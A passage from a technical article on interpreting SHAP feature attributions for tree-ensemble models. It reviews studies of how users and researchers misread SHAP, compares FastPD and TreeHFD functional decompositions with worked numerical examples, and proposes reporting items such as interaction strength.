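Later studies found similar confusion but were smaller or less systematic. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight SHAP users said the plots were very confusing and that inconsistent scales misled them about the size of contributions. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, one participant said SHAP helped them understand the model, while two called its explanations potentially misleading.

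*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers, 94% of which used SHAP. In 75.4% of the papers, researchers drew conclusions about the direction of a feature's influence, and in 97.8% they drew conclusions about its strength. In 42.5%, they treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world. That share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals.

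Wang and colleagues then tested such conclusions on 81 synthetic datasets of 5,000 rows each, varying the number of features, their correlation, and the number of squared and interaction terms. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model and explained the best one. To test conclusions about strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the model and once for the generating function, and compared the two rankings. Agreement was high on average, but the rank correlation fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. Because both rankings use Shapley values, a perfect correlation would mean only that the model's error did not change the ranking, not that the bars represent main effects.

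The direction test checks whether a feature's attribution and the true output move the same way when the feature changes. This test does penalize how Shapley values split interactions. In the two-feature test function, even exact attributions would score only 50% for x1, because its attribution stays at zero when x2 is −1. They would score 100% for x2 even though it has no main effect, so a high direction score is also weak evidence that attributions match main effects.

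Disagreement between the SHAP rankings of similarly accurate models can also be a warning that the rankings may be wrong. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. On one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and 11th of 20 in another. Across datasets, how well the rankings matched the generating function correlated strongly with agreement between the models' SHAP rankings (0.79), but hardly at all with agreement between their predictions (0.09).

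### Reporting the components instead

The alternative is to plot the main effects and interactions themselves. For a tree ensemble, Liu and colleagues' FastPD computes them from the interventional value function:

1. Send the background rows through each tree. At every leaf, and for every subset of the features on the path to it, record which rows would reach the leaf if the splits on those features didn't count.
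2. To find the expected output for a coalition S at a point x, follow the branch that x takes at splits on features in S, and follow both branches at all other splits.
3. Multiply the value of each leaf reached by the share of background rows recorded for S, and add up the products.
4. Add up the results for all trees. Then subtract the parts that belong to smaller sets of features, as in the derivation of functional ANOVA components.

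In the four-leaf tree for the test function, when the two features have a correlation of 0.8, nine of the 20 background rows reach the leaf with the value 3, where both features equal 1. Ten would reach it if the splits on x1 were ignored, so that leaf gets a weight of 10/20 when x1 is known to be 1. The leaf with the value −1 gets the same weight, so the expected output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The records use the whole background sample, which avoids the errors of path-dependent TreeSHAP. FastPD can reuse the records for every point. Tree depth is the main limit. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves with up to five features on each path, so it needs at most 1,024 records. At depth 10, the maximum is about a million. Liu and colleagues note that storing counts instead of lists of rows saves memory.

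*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the generalized functional ANOVA instead. TreeHFD uses each tree's thresholds to divide every feature's range into intervals and each pair of features into a grid. It then uses least squares to find a number for each interval and grid cell. The fit has to reproduce the tree's output while keeping the average of each interaction at zero within every interval of either feature. Adding up the results over all trees gives the ensemble's components.

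The two methods target the same components when the features are independent. With a correlation of 0.8, they split the test function's output of 3 at (1, 1) differently:

| Component | FastPD | TreeHFD |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| x1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| x2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 together | 3.6 | 0.4 |

FastPD's curve for x2 is a flat line at −1.6. Someone who reads its height instead of its shape would think that x2 always lowers the output. Centering each curve at zero prevents this misreading.

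The computation TreeHFD needs grows in proportion to the number of rows and exponentially with tree depth. By default, it includes interactions between at most two features. With this limit, it left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of the XGBoost models' output unexplained on nine real datasets.

Bénard also tested TreeHFD on the function sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4, with six normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. As in the earlier example with this correlation, the true main effect of x2 is 0.4·(x2² − 1), which has a variance of 0.32. TreeHFD estimated this effect with a mean squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.23 for XGBoost's TreeSHAP interaction values. TreeSHAP isn't designed to estimate TreeHFD's target components, but its values were closer to them than to the exact interventional or observational components for every main effect and interaction in the function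 except the main effect of x2.

TreeSHAP's main effects were also noisier on the real datasets, changing more between similar points. In the California housing data, TreeHFD's curve for longitude had a clear peak in prices around San Francisco, which was barely visible in TreeSHAP's curve.

### The case for one number per feature

Components take much longer to read than attributions. With 20 features, there are 20 plots of main effects and 190 of two-way interactions. Even for a single prediction, a list of these components would have 210 entries instead of 20 attributions. One participant in the 2023 user study already complained of "too many bars and numbers" in the SHAP plots.

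Liu and colleagues suggest leaving out higher-order interactions and reporting the average difference between the shortened model and the original. Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and two-way interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output. But this can still leave many plots, and someone who wants to know why a bank rejected an application needs a short answer whose parts add up to the decision.

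Components also depend on definitions that readers may not know. In the table above, FastPD and TreeHFD give different main effects for both features and different values for their interaction. But splitting each method's interaction equally between the features gives the same attributions, 1.2 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. This holds at every point of the test function, though not for every function, so a single number per feature can be less sensitive to the choice of decomposition than the components are.

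Each feature's attribution is also close to its main effect when interactions are weak, so reporting only the attributions loses little information. When interactions are strong, a main effect alone can mislead as much as an attribution. In the test function, for example, the main effect of x2 is zero although x2 always matters. A reasonable compromise is to show one number per feature, state how strong the interactions are, and plot the few largest interactions.

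### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks for:

- the model and the output being explained
- what counts as a feature, and whether the plots show signed or absolute values
- the background sample
- the value function
- the algorithm's way of choosing coalitions
- the axioms that the method satisfies
- the computing budget, random seeds and uncertainty
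- a check that the attributions change when one randomizes the model or the data
- a measure of faithfulness or stability
- known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

The example for a credit-risk model lists several details, including interventional TreeSHAP, 1,000 background rows, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. The researchers state there that the computation has no sampling error. There is none from sampling coalitions, but drawing the 1,000 rows from a larger training set still causes some. If they used the shap package with its default settings, it would also have kept only 100 of those rows.

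The checklist omits the strength of interactions, which determines whether readers can treat attributions as main effects. One measure of this strength is the share of the output's variance that the best additive approximation leaves unexplained. Training an additive model on a fitted model's outputs gives an estimate of this share. The share depends on the input distribution. For the test function, it is 80% when the inputs are independent and 59% when their correlation is 0.8. To see which features the interactions affect, one can calculate the share of variance in each feature's attributions that the feature's own value doesn't explain.

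If the conclusions concern the generating function, a report should also say how well the attributions of several equally accurate models agree. For the two-feature test function with independent inputs, which involves no fitted model, the essential entries are short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| output explained | the value of the function itself |
| value function | interventional |
| background sample | four rows, one for each combination of inputs |
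| algorithm and variant | KernelSHAP, with no penalty on the regression |
| coalition budget | all four coalitions |
| interaction strength, whole function | 80% of the output's variance |
| interaction strength, by feature | 50% of the variance of x1's attributions, 100% for x2 |
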